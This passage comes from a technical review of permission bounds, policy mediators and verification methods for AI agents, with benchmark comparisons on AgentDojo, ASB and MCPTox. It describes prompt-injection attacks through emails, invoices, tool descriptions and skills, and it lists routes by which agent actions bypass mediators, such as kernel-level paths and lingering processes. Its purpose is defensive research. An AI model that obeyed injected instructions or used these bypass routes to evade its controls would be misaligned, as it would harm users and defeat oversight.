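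They then analysed 43 unmodified agents from public repositories. ACaM found 123 paths that led to code execution or exposed credentials, and they confirmed by hand that every path existed in the code. They built working attacks for ten of the serious findings. In two of these, the attacker's code ran when the agent started, before the model made any decision, so safety training could not have prevented it.

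ACaM describes the largest set of effects that the code permits. Someone still has to decide which of them a particular request needs.

### Limits written by people

According to Rashidi's review, a project called ShellSieve collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, had a language model propose ways around them, and tested the bypasses in a sandbox. Between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists failed, depending on the type of bypass. An operating system usually offers many commands with the same effect, so a list that forbids one of them leaves the others available.

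Lists of permitted operations work better when they match the task. Zhang and colleagues added the exact list of necessary tools to the agents' prompts. This greatly reduced unnecessary calls, and the agents still called the tools they needed. The test did not measure whether the agents used those tools correctly, and nothing enforced the lists. Still, the result suggests that a tight limit need not hinder an agent if it includes every tool the task needs.

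The lists came from the benchmark's answer key, which a company does not have. The company would need a new list for each request, and writing one by hand for an invoice could often take as long as paying the invoice. Rashidi also points out that all the enforcement systems in his review assume an honest policy author, and none deals with that author's mistakes.

### Progent lets a model draft the rules

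In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the mediator refuses any call that no rule allows.

In their example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The policy develops as follows:

1. At first, the agent may only search for that email.
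2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The drafting model proposes permission to read mail, look up the account and post messages.
3. The lookup returns the account's name, and the model restricts posting to that account.
4. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the inbox. If this fools the drafting model, it proposes permission to send mail.

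The second and fourth steps look alike. Both add permissions because of something the agent read in an email, and the drafting model may be unable to tell which of them serves the user. Progent therefore does not rely on the model to decide. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A change from *P* to *P*′ takes effect automatically if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once, searches for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* does not. If it finds one, the change needs approval. A change that adds one permission needs approval even if it also removes another, because otherwise an attacker could swap a harmless permission for a dangerous one.

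Permissions then cannot grow without approval, even if the drafting model follows an attacker's instructions. Shi and colleagues contrast this with Conseca, an earlier system that also has a model generate the policy but does not check the result deterministically.

The solver cannot correct the first policy, because there is no earlier one to compare it with. The model drafts it before reading any outside text, so an attacker cannot influence it by email, but the model can still misjudge the request. In tests on Agent Security Bench (ASB), attackers supplied their own tools. Most successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and the drafting model allowed them. Manually refined rules stopped all of these attacks.

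### APEX fixes a contract in advance

*APEX* (2026) describes a system that fixes the agent's permissions for the whole task. Before the agent reads any outside content, the system turns the user's request into a contract that specifies the permitted effects and where each argument must come from.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks the invoice agent to pay Acme's latest invoice. The contract would contain four kinds of clause:

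- **Acquire:** read Acme's invoices.
- **Conditional:** select the one with the latest date.
- **Derive:** take the account number and the amount from that invoice.
- **Effect:** pay that amount to that account.

When the agent proposes a payment, APEX traces each argument back to the clauses that should have produced it and recomputes the value from its record of what the tools returned. If a hostile note in an older invoice leads the agent to propose a different account number, the number does not match the recomputed value and APEX refuses the payment. A Progent policy that allowed payments to any account would allow this one. When a clause leaves several possible values, a language model chooses among them but cannot introduce a new one.

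APEX also plants decoys in the text the agent reads. It might add an invoice with a random account number and a date so early that the contract's rule would never select it. If that number appears in a proposed payment, the agent has used information the request did not require, and APEX blocks the payment.

Because APEX writes the contract first, injected text cannot widen it. Any error comes from misreading the user's own request. A vague request can produce a contract that is too strict and blocks legitimate work. Some requests do not fit this approach at all, because the user has deliberately left the decision to someone else. *APEX* gives the example of "execute the TODOs in this email". Progent's updates make this kind of request possible, but Progent then has to ask somebody about each expansion.

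Neither system helps if the harmful effect is part of what the user asked for. If Acme's latest invoice itself contains a false account number, paying that account satisfies the contract.

### Permissions that end with a subtask

An agent may need a permission for only a few minutes. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a mediator for coding agents that grants permissions for one subtask and removes them afterwards. It follows a written contract that specifies the initial permissions, the extra permissions the agent may request, the events that end each extra permission, and what remains forbidden throughout.

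In the main example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and carry it over to a second. It starts with the first file and its tests. It asks to read some notes on packaging, and PORTICO refuses because the contract does not mention them. It then asks for the second file, which the contract allows, so PORTICO issues handles, which are single-purpose capabilities for reading and writing that file. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handles, and a later attempt to use them fails. PORTICO must start the tests itself, because the agent's claim to have finished a subtask does not count as evidence.

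Santos-Grueiro compared several arrangements using Qwen3-Coder 30B. The tests included 37 coding tasks that often required files outside the initial permissions and 17 scenarios that tempted the agent with forbidden resources. Each ran five times.

| Arrangement | Coding tasks completed | Coding runs that stayed within scope | Temptation runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 97% | 92% | 100% |
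| Fixed list of permitted tools and paths | 97% | 92% | 82% |
| PORTICO, initial permissions only | 21% | 100% | 0% |
| PORTICO with temporary permissions | 87% | 100% | 0% |

The tight fixed bound prevented every violation but kept the agent from finishing four out of five tasks. Temporary permissions recovered most of the lost work. The remaining failures came partly from grants that were still too narrow and partly from unanticipated needs that the contract did not cover.

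The violation figures are less informative than the task-completion figures, because the same contract both set PORTICO's limits and defined what counted as a violation, so a mistake in it would have affected both. In a separate small test, Santos-Grueiro switched off only the cancellation of permissions. The agent finished all ten runs with or without cancellation, so cancelling permissions did not reduce the work it completed. It could reuse an old permission in all ten runs without cancellation and in none with it.

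### What the limits cost on benchmarks

This comparison starts with three systems from 2025, CaMeL, FIDES and Progent. CaMeL derives the agent's program from the user's request, so untrusted data cannot change which steps the program takes. CaMeL and FIDES both track data. According to the Progent paper by Shi and colleagues, CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal structure and makes the agent less useful, while FIDES labels data for secrecy and trustworthiness, and somebody must assign those labels to each source in advance. Progent only needs a module between the agent and its tools.

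With gpt-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The benefit was smaller for models that already resisted attacks, such as Claude Sonnet 4, where the rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8 to 0.5 percent.

*APEX* tested CaMeL and Progent again in 2026 with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and added two simpler methods. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, but doesn't limit what the agent may do. Tool Filter has a model choose the necessary tools before the task starts and removes the rest, which makes it a plain capability bound.

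| AgentDojo | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.7% | 73.8% | 17.0% |
| Spotlighting | 94.9% | 87.0% | 0.2% |
| Tool Filter | 21.7% | 22.4% | 0.2% |
| CaMeL | 76.3% | 74.9% | 1.1% |
| Progent | 87.6% | 77.7% | 0.6% |
| APEX | 86.6% | 80.3% | 0.0% |

| ASB | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
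|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 88.2% | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| Spotlighting | 92.2% | 62.1% | 51.1% |
| Tool Filter | 47.1% | 50.9% | 15.3% |
| CaMeL | 88.2% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| Progent | 52.9% | 47.2% | 14.3% |
| APEX | 90.2% | 85.1% | 0.0% |

A tight bound can make an agent much less useful when a model sets it once and cannot revise it. Tool Filter, which works this way, stopped nearly every attack on AgentDojo, but the agent completed fewer than a quarter of its ordinary tasks. APEX also fixes its limits in advance, yet task completion fell by only two percentage points. Its contract lets the agent choose its own steps and restricts only effects and the sources of their arguments.

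AgentDojo no longer separates the better defences very well. Of its 629 attacks, Progent let through about four, CaMeL about seven, and spotlighting one, although spotlighting places no limits on the agent. On ASB, spotlighting barely helped. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo may therefore mean that the model ignored the attacks, not that the limits would contain a model that followed them.

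Progent's results also differed greatly between the two studies. In its designers' tests on ASB with gpt-4o, it let through 3.9 percent of attacks and reduced useful work only slightly. When APEX's designers tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it let through 14.3 percent, and the agent completed only 52.9 percent of ordinary tasks. The drafting model, the benchmark version and the set-up may all have contributed to the difference. APEX's designers also had more reason to tune their own system than to tune its rivals.

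APEX had similar results on two newer benchmarks. In MCPTox, attackers hide instructions in tool descriptions. APEX reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 36.2 percent to zero and raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 41.3 to 75.5 percent. In SkillInject, where the instructions are inside an agent's skills, APEX reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 28.9 to 0.6 percent, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 83.3 to 78.9 percent.

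An agent's usefulness depends as much on how the system responds to a refusal as on the limits themselves. APEX can rebuild a refused proposal from values it has already verified, or hand the rest of the task to a fresh agent that has not read the hostile text. With this recovery step switched off, the agent completed 62.2 percent of ASB tasks under attack instead of 85.1 percent. No attack succeeded in either case. CapScope left the model to handle refusals by itself, and the model spent much of its extra time on repeated refusals.

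APEX also needs extra calls to a language model. On ASB it used about as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as Spotlighting. On MCPTox and SkillInject it used more than most of the other defences, mainly to design decoys and recover from refusals.

Limiting an agent's code can leave it nearly as useful. With TACIT, agents that wrote typed programs completed about as many ordinary customer-service and coding tasks as agents that made unrestricted tool calls.

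### Asking a person

If nobody can set the right limits in advance, the harness can ask the user when the agent needs more. This works only if the user reads the question. *Android Permissions* (Ha, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. At that time, Android showed an app's permissions before installation and let the user cancel. In each study, only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions.

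An agent can ask for permission far more often than a phone does. Somebody who has approved forty harmless requests has little reason to read the next one carefully, and a harmful one may look like all the others. False alarms from a classifier have the same effect, since they can outnumber true ones by a hundred to one. According to Rashidi, a review of 290 public reports of misuse found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and facing constant requests for approval.

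Tight limits interrupt an agent's work less if the system asks for approval only when a policy change expands the agent's permissions. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, 6 percent of policy changes were expansions. At that rate, a task with 50 changes would produce about three approval requests, instead of one for every tool call.

Shi and colleagues also compared four ways of handling these requests:

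- **No updates.** The first policy stays in force for the whole task. This stopped many attacks, but the agent could not adapt when it learned something new.
- **Automatic refusal.** Narrower policies take effect and wider ones do not. This was the safest of the automatic options.
- **Automatic approval.** Every change takes effect. The agent completed more tasks than without updates, and 1.0 percent of attacks succeeded.
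- **Human review.** A person checks the first policy and every expansion. No attack succeeded.

Human review removed only the last 1 percent of successful attacks, but the reviewers knew they were taking part in a security test. Automatic approval, which represents a user who always clicks "yes", performed well because the drafting model seldom proposed what the attacker wanted. But it leaves Progent with no guarantees about expansions, so Progent's safety again depends on the model's judgement.

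Approval alone became impractical for Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which can run code and change resources that customers depend on in live cloud systems. Mehta and Agarwal (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describe what Microsoft learned from a year of using the agent in production. Microsoft gives it narrow permissions and short-lived credentials, and requires approval for changes. But if every meaningful action needs approval, they argue, a person is still operating the system "one click at a time".

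Mehta and Agarwal assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, whether because of a hostile line in a log file or its own error. Prompt instructions cannot prevent this. Controls that the agent can inspect or influence are not enough either, because it might use a tool to get around them. Microsoft therefore moved the controls into the runtime around the model to make many more actions safe enough to run without approval. Mehta and Agarwal would keep human review for irreversible actions with serious consequences.

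Making an agent's actions reversible reduces the harm that surplus permissions can do, without removing any of them. If the invoice agent's runtime keeps every earlier version of the ledger, the company can let the agent write entries without asking. An email that discloses the ledger should still wait for the bookkeeper's approval, because the disclosure can't be undone.

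## How can anyone verify that the limits hold?

The company that runs the invoice agent relies on the combined rule: an effect occurs only if its operation is in the bound and the policy allows it. To verify this, someone has to establish four things:

1. The bound is sound, meaning that the agent's programs cannot cause an effect outside it.
2. Every effect reaches the mediator.
3. The mediator's code decides requests as the policy prescribes.
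4. The policy expresses what the company meant.

A failure in any one of them can let a harmful payment through. For example, the agent might reach the bank by a route that avoids the mediator, or the policy might permit the wrong payments. For the first three, researchers can prove theorems about an exact description of the system, then test whether the running software matches it. They can't do this for the fourth because it has no exact description.

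### Is the bound sound?

In Scala's capture checking, a bound is sound if no program that compiles can use a capability missing from its type. Scala is too large for a complete proof, so researchers work with a calculus, a small language that contains only the features under study. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) presents the calculus behind Scala's rebuilt capture checker, with proofs written in Lean, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before.

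The proof of type soundness has two parts. The first shows that if a correctly typed program takes a step, what remains is still correctly typed. The second shows that a correctly typed program has either finished or can take another step. Together they imply that such a program never gets stuck, meaning it never reaches an operation that has no defined result.

They then used this result to show that capabilities cannot escape. They added a block that supplies a capability, and defined the calculus so that a program gets stuck if it uses the capability outside that block. Correctly typed programs never get stuck, so they never use the capability outside its block. TACIT relies on the same principle when it supplies a file-system capability for one block only.

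Several gaps separate this theorem from TACIT's guarantee. Programmers do not write in the core calculus, so Xu and colleagues defined a second calculus, closer to Scala's own notation, and a translation from it to the core. They proved by hand, not in Lean, that the translation preserves types. The theorems also do not cover the compiler's code. Earlier attempts to add one of these features to Scala 3 did contain several soundness errors, which were part of the reason for designing a new calculus.

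Library code adds exceptions to the compiler's checks, and a person has to justify each one. When Xu and colleagues converted Scala's collections library and some related code (about 31,000 lines), they had to use 5 unsafe casts and, in 25 other places, discard a capture set without the compiler's approval.

TACIT also depends on safe mode, the restricted form of Scala in which agents write their programs. Odersky and colleagues state that safe mode still needs a "semantic soundness argument" to establish that programs cannot forge capabilities or avoid the need for them, and that a function the compiler accepts as pure has no side effects. Until someone supplies that argument, TACIT's protection of secrets rests on proofs about a smaller language and on the designers' choice of which Scala features to forbid.

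An ordinary soundness proof covers only code that obeys the typing rules throughout. That is not enough for TACIT, which also lets programmers mark library code as safe even though it breaks those rules. Odersky and colleagues give the example of a cache, which stores a function's results to avoid computing them again. The cache changes a variable, which safe mode would normally forbid, so the programmer has to show that the variable only ever holds earlier results and that the function always returns the same result for the same input. A semantic proof defines how code of each type must behave, so someone can prove separately that a module like this meets the definition. The RustBelt project did this for the programming language Rust.

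*System Capybara* (2026) contains a semantic proof for another calculus with tracked capabilities. The proof treats a capture set as a list of the memory cells a program may touch and how it may use each one. The main proof is in Lean, but the translation from the fuller language is again on paper. The results include type safety and memory safety, which Odersky and colleagues name as prerequisites for the first of their two properties. *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* (2026) lists further Lean proofs for a calculus with capture sets, including one of effect safety. These proofs are useful groundwork, but they still have to be connected to the restrictions that safe mode imposes on Scala.

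### Checking an agent's skills in layers

Many agents use skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) proposes a way to prove that a skill stays within the capabilities its manifest declares. An analysis can work out the scripts' effects from their code, but it cannot work out the language model's choices, so Metere treats the model as an opponent that may request anything.

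Let *D* be the set of declared capabilities, and let *τ* be the record of a session. The record contains every tool call the model requested, even if the runtime refused it, and every effect the scripts caused. The skill meets the requirement if

*caps*(*τ*) ⊆ *D*

where *caps*(*τ*) is the set of capabilities that appear anywhere in the record. A manifest may declare more than the skill uses, since a person can notice the surplus later by comparing the two. Metere's method has three layers of analysis, followed by a check during the session:

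- **Static analysis of the scripts.** The analysis runs each script on summaries instead of real values, such as a pattern in place of a path or a range in place of a number. The result is a set that includes every effect the script can cause. If the analysis cannot interpret an operation, it has to assume any effect at all. This layer does not cover the model's requests.
- **Types for tool calls.** A refinement type is an ordinary type with a condition attached. Here the condition is that the call's capability belongs to *D*, and the runtime rejects calls that fail it. This restricts each call separately, but not the sequence of calls.
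- **Bounded model checking.** A program goes through every sequence of up to *K* calls and looks for one in which the actual effects differ from those the runtime approved and recorded. Longer sequences remain unexamined, so Metere matches *K* to the number of calls the runtime can hold back at once.
- **Comparison at the end of the session.** The runtime compares the effects that occurred with its record of approved ones. According to Metere, the only matter left for this step is the model's freedom not to act.

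The third layer is practical only because it ignores the arguments of each call. A call either uses one of the |*D*| declared capabilities or falls outside them, so there are (|*D*| + 1)^*K* sequences of length *K*. For the invoice agent's three operations and *K* = 8, there are 65,536 sequences. With ten capabilities there are about 214 million, which a computer can still search.

Ignoring the arguments also weakens Metere's claim that a hostile model can leak at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits through each tool call, which is two bits for the invoice agent. This limit counts only the choice of capability, but a payment also has a reference field, where four freely chosen digits carry about 13 bits. The method can therefore show that a skill uses only the declared operations, but not that it leaks no secrets.

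The results of the analysis go into a signed bundle that comes with the skill. The runtime checks the bundle again when it starts, so the user does not have to trust the developer who produced it. Metere has built the method into his own framework, with 53 unit tests and a demonstration on a sample skill. This is too little evidence to tell how many ordinary skills would pass. He also assumes that the runtime can intercept every tool call, which is part of complete mediation.

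### A proof that a check precedes every effect

McCann (2026), in *Algebraic Semantics of Governed Execution*, proves complete mediation for a model of AI workflows in which every effect goes through a wrapper. The proof uses a permission flag that is initially off. A successful check turns the flag on, and a failed check turns it off. An effect is legal only while the flag is on, and each effect turns the flag off. A workflow that pays two suppliers therefore needs two successful checks, because the first payment turns the flag off.

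McCann shows that every program in the model obeys this rule when it runs inside the wrapper. A second theorem gives each program a capability bound and shows that the program stays within it. A program with an empty bound can produce only messages for monitoring. Together, the two theorems resemble the combined rule for bounds and effect checks. The proof assistant Rocq has checked all 454 theorems in the development.

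The theorems establish that a successful check comes before each effect, but not that the check was right to succeed. A wrapper that approved every request would satisfy them. They also depend on several simplifications:

- Programs consist of four kinds of step: pure computation, calls to a language model, access to memory and calls to other programs.
- Steps run one after another, so the model does not cover simultaneous requests.
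- The log uses a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of each entry so that people can detect later changes. McCann assumes that two different entries never have the same fingerprint. Real hash functions only make such pairs extremely hard to find.

McCann's company makes the product that the model describes, so independent review of the assumptions would be valuable. The proof assistant has checked the reasoning, but it cannot check whether the model leaves out something important.

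### Does every effect reach the mediator?

In McCann's model, programs have no way to cause an effect except through the wrapper. A real harness has many. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 classes of path by which a model's decision can lead to an effect. Examples are a call to a remote tool server, a command in a separate process, and a direct network connection. They then work out which classes a control can check from each of eight places in the system:

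| Placement of the control | Classes it always checks (of 15) |
|---|---|
| No control | 0 |
| Gateway between the harness and remote tool servers | 1 |
| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 |
| The harness's permission system and a gateway | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 |
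| Operating-system kernel | 13 |

Some other classes depend on how a company sets up its system. For example, a gateway checks a sub-agent's actions only if the sub-agent inherits the gateway's settings.

Five classes bypass every placement outside the kernel:

- operations that a tool carries out directly inside the harness's process
- traffic through a helper program on the same computer
- jobs that the harness hands to a scheduler or background service
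- processes that continue after their tool call has ended
- requests that a tool server sends back to the harness

Combining these placements does not help, because none of them covers any of the five classes. The kernel covers four of the five, including scheduled jobs if the control monitors the operations those jobs eventually perform. The fifth is a tool whose effects stay in the harness's memory, which the harness can check itself.

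Kernel controls cover a wide range of actions but record little about each one. They can record that a process contacted the bank's server, but not which tool call was responsible or how much money it involved. They also record processes unrelated to the agent. The company's payment rules therefore need a mediator that receives the tool call, while the kernel is better for catching actions that never went through a tool call.

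### Testing coverage against the kernel's record

The figures in the table come from analysing the designs. To test them, Toyoda and colleagues built a test system, also called guardscope, that compares a control's log with an independent record from the kernel. A test run has four steps:

1. The system requests an action that the policy forbids. It continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal. Otherwise, a control that had started but had not yet begun enforcing its rules would make later actions look as if they had bypassed it.
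2. It replays 15 fixed actions through a real harness. No language model takes part, so every run contains the same actions.
3. A separate sensor in the kernel records what happens. The control's log counts only as a claim, which the system compares with the sensor's record.
4. If the control claims to have refused an action, the system confirms that the kernel has no trace of it.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, read credentials or contacted the network directly. Microsoft's gateway and the harness's permission system together checked all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, a kernel control, checked none of the tool calls and seven of the other eight actions, missing the eighth because of a documented gap. Together, these controls would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but no run combined all three.

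ActPlane's 7 out of 15 is not directly comparable with the 13 out of 15 in the table, because the table counts classes of path, while the test counts individual actions from only four of those classes. The result does show that being in the kernel is not enough. A kernel control checks only the operations for which its developers have installed hooks, the points where the kernel passes control to it. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions, so a company cannot assume that a result for one version applies to another. To let others repeat a run, guardscope records the exact version of each component.

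The other 11 classes remain untested. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of classes in discussions with AI models, and there is no proof that it is complete. "Checked" means only that the action reached the control, which may still decide wrongly. ActPlane refused one action, which is very little evidence of how well it decides.

### Does the mediator follow its policy?

Programmers can test a mediator by comparing its decisions with those of a simpler version they understand better. A well-known example is Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that began at Amazon. Toyoda and colleagues list it among the languages companies use to write policies for agent gateways, and Odersky and colleagues mention that Amazon's agent service Bedrock AgentCore uses it.

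Cedar allows a request only if at least one rule in its policy permits it and no rule forbids it. Its developers wrote this decision procedure twice. One version is a short formal model in Lean. They have proved theorems about it, for example that a forbidding rule always overrides a permitting one. The other version is the faster Rust program that products use. In a method called differential testing, a tool generates random policies and requests, runs both versions on them, and reports any difference.

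McCann tested his runtime in a similar way. He used Rocq to convert parts of the formal model into an executable program, then compared it with two versions written in another language on more than 70,000 random sequences of requests. Their results never differed. In an earlier round, the 188th input had exposed an error in how the system handled capabilities.

If two programs agree on 70,000 independent random inputs, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 1 in 23,000 inputs of the same kind. That is good evidence about ordinary use but weaker evidence about attacks, because an attacker may search for the rare input on which the programs differ. The test also compares only the parts that exist in both versions. In McCann's system, the code that connects the converted program to the rest of the runtime has no proof.

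Cedar ignores any rule it cannot evaluate, such as one that refers to a purchase order's amount when the request does not include the amount. This is safe if the rule would have permitted the request, but if it would have forbidden the request, another rule may now let it through. Cedar's validator can find most of these evaluation errors before a policy takes effect, so a company should treat its warnings as faults to correct.

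### Does the policy match what people meant?

Reviewers can find mistakes in the rules themselves by checking what a policy would permit. Cedar's rules have no loops, so a program can translate them exactly into logical formulas. An SMT solver, like the one in Progent, can then search all possible requests at once.

Take the invoice agent's payment rule. Let *p* be true if the payee is on the approved list. Let *t* be the amount already paid that day, *a* the amount of the new payment and *o* the amount on the purchase order. The original policy permits a payment if

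*p* and *t* + *a* ≤ 10,000

The company now wants every payment to match its purchase order, so an employee adds a second permitting rule for payments where *a* = *o*. Because one permitting rule is enough, the policy now allows a payment if

(*p* and *t* + *a* ≤ 10,000) or *a* = *o*

To test the daily limit, the employee asks the solver whether any request satisfies this condition and also has *t* + *a* > 10,000. The part in brackets is false whenever *t* + *a* > 10,000, so the solver looks for a request where *a* = *o*. It might return *t* = 9,000 and *a* = *o* = 4,200, a payment that would bring the day's total to 13,200 euros. The payee would not have to be on the approved list.

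The employee meant to add a restriction but wrote an extra permission. The correction is to forbid payments where *a* and *o* differ. The policy then allows a payment only if

*p* and *t* + *a* ≤ 10,000 and *a* = *o*

The same query now has no solution. The solver has ruled out every combination of values, which proves that the policy never permits a payment for which *t* + *a* exceeds 10,000. The proof assumes that the mediator supplies the correct value of *t*, but a mediator without a lock may supply an outdated one.

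Odersky and colleagues point out that such policies offer little more than access lists, so a query cannot show whether a payment's reference field contains a confidential record.

### Why no proof closes the gap

A solver checks only the properties that someone specifies. Suppose nobody has it check negative amounts. A supplier issues a credit note, and someone enters it as a purchase order for −5,000 euros. If the agent then requests a payment of −5,000 euros to that supplier, the corrected policy allows it. The bank will probably reject the request, but a mediator that updates its total before calling the bank has already reduced *t* from 9,000 to 4,000. The agent can now make another 6,000 euros of payments, for an actual total of 15,000. The policy's arithmetic is correct, but it relies on an unstated assumption that amounts are positive.

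Adding the rule *a* > 0 corrects this mistake, but no proof can show that the policy has no others. A proof connects exact statements, such as a policy and a specification, and the company's intention is not an exact statement until someone writes it down. The written version can also be wrong or incomplete, so proving that the policy satisfies a more detailed specification does not show that the specification is right. The proof is still worth doing, because a mistake then has to occur in both documents to go unnoticed.

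Sometimes the company has no settled intention to write down. It may never have decided which day's limit applies to a payment requested just before midnight and completed just after. Its intentions also change without anyone updating the rules, for example when it stops trusting a supplier who is still on the approved list.

### Tests of particular requests

The bookkeeper may find it hard to judge a formula, but she can usually say whether a particular payment should go through. The company can therefore ask her for examples before anyone writes the policy, and then use them as tests. For the invoice agent, the tests might include these:

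| Request | Correct result | What a wrong result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Email the ledger to an outside address | Refuse | The bound is too wide, or mail has another route |
| Pay 9,000 euros to a new account | Refuse | The rule about payees is missing or wrong |
| Make a seventh payment of 1,500 euros in one day | Refuse | The mediator does not keep the total correctly |
| Pay −5,000 euros | Refuse | The policy assumes positive amounts |
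| Make two 6,000-euro payments at the same moment | Allow only one | The mediator does not lock the total |
| Pay an approved supplier 4,200 euros that match the order | Allow | The limits are too tight |

The requests should go through the whole system, connected to a test version of the bank. Testing the policy alone would not reveal a second route to the bank or an error in the mediator. As in guardscope, a refusal should count only if the bank has no trace of the payment. The test in the last row of the table is also needed, because a mediator that refused everything would pass the first four.

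A second group of tests checks whether the system fails closed, meaning it refuses requests when one of its parts breaks. The testers can disconnect the list of approved suppliers, remove the policy file or stop the mediator, then request a payment that would normally succeed. The payment should fail each time. They should also test delays. In McCann's model, a refused workflow loops forever, so the real runtime uses a time limit to detect the refusal. If a harness treated this timeout as a temporary fault and sent the request directly to the bank, the bank would make a payment that the system had refused.

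The testers can also check the tests themselves with a method called mutation testing. They remove one rule from a copy of the policy and run the tests again. If every test still passes without the rule about payees, none of them checks that rule, and the company needs to add one that does.

All these tests use requests chosen in advance, but an attacker can study the refusals and try something else. Toyoda and colleagues know of only one published study in which the attacks adapted to a policy-based mediator. Progent's defence held in that study, which tested it on AgentDojo, but the study used a single attack template.
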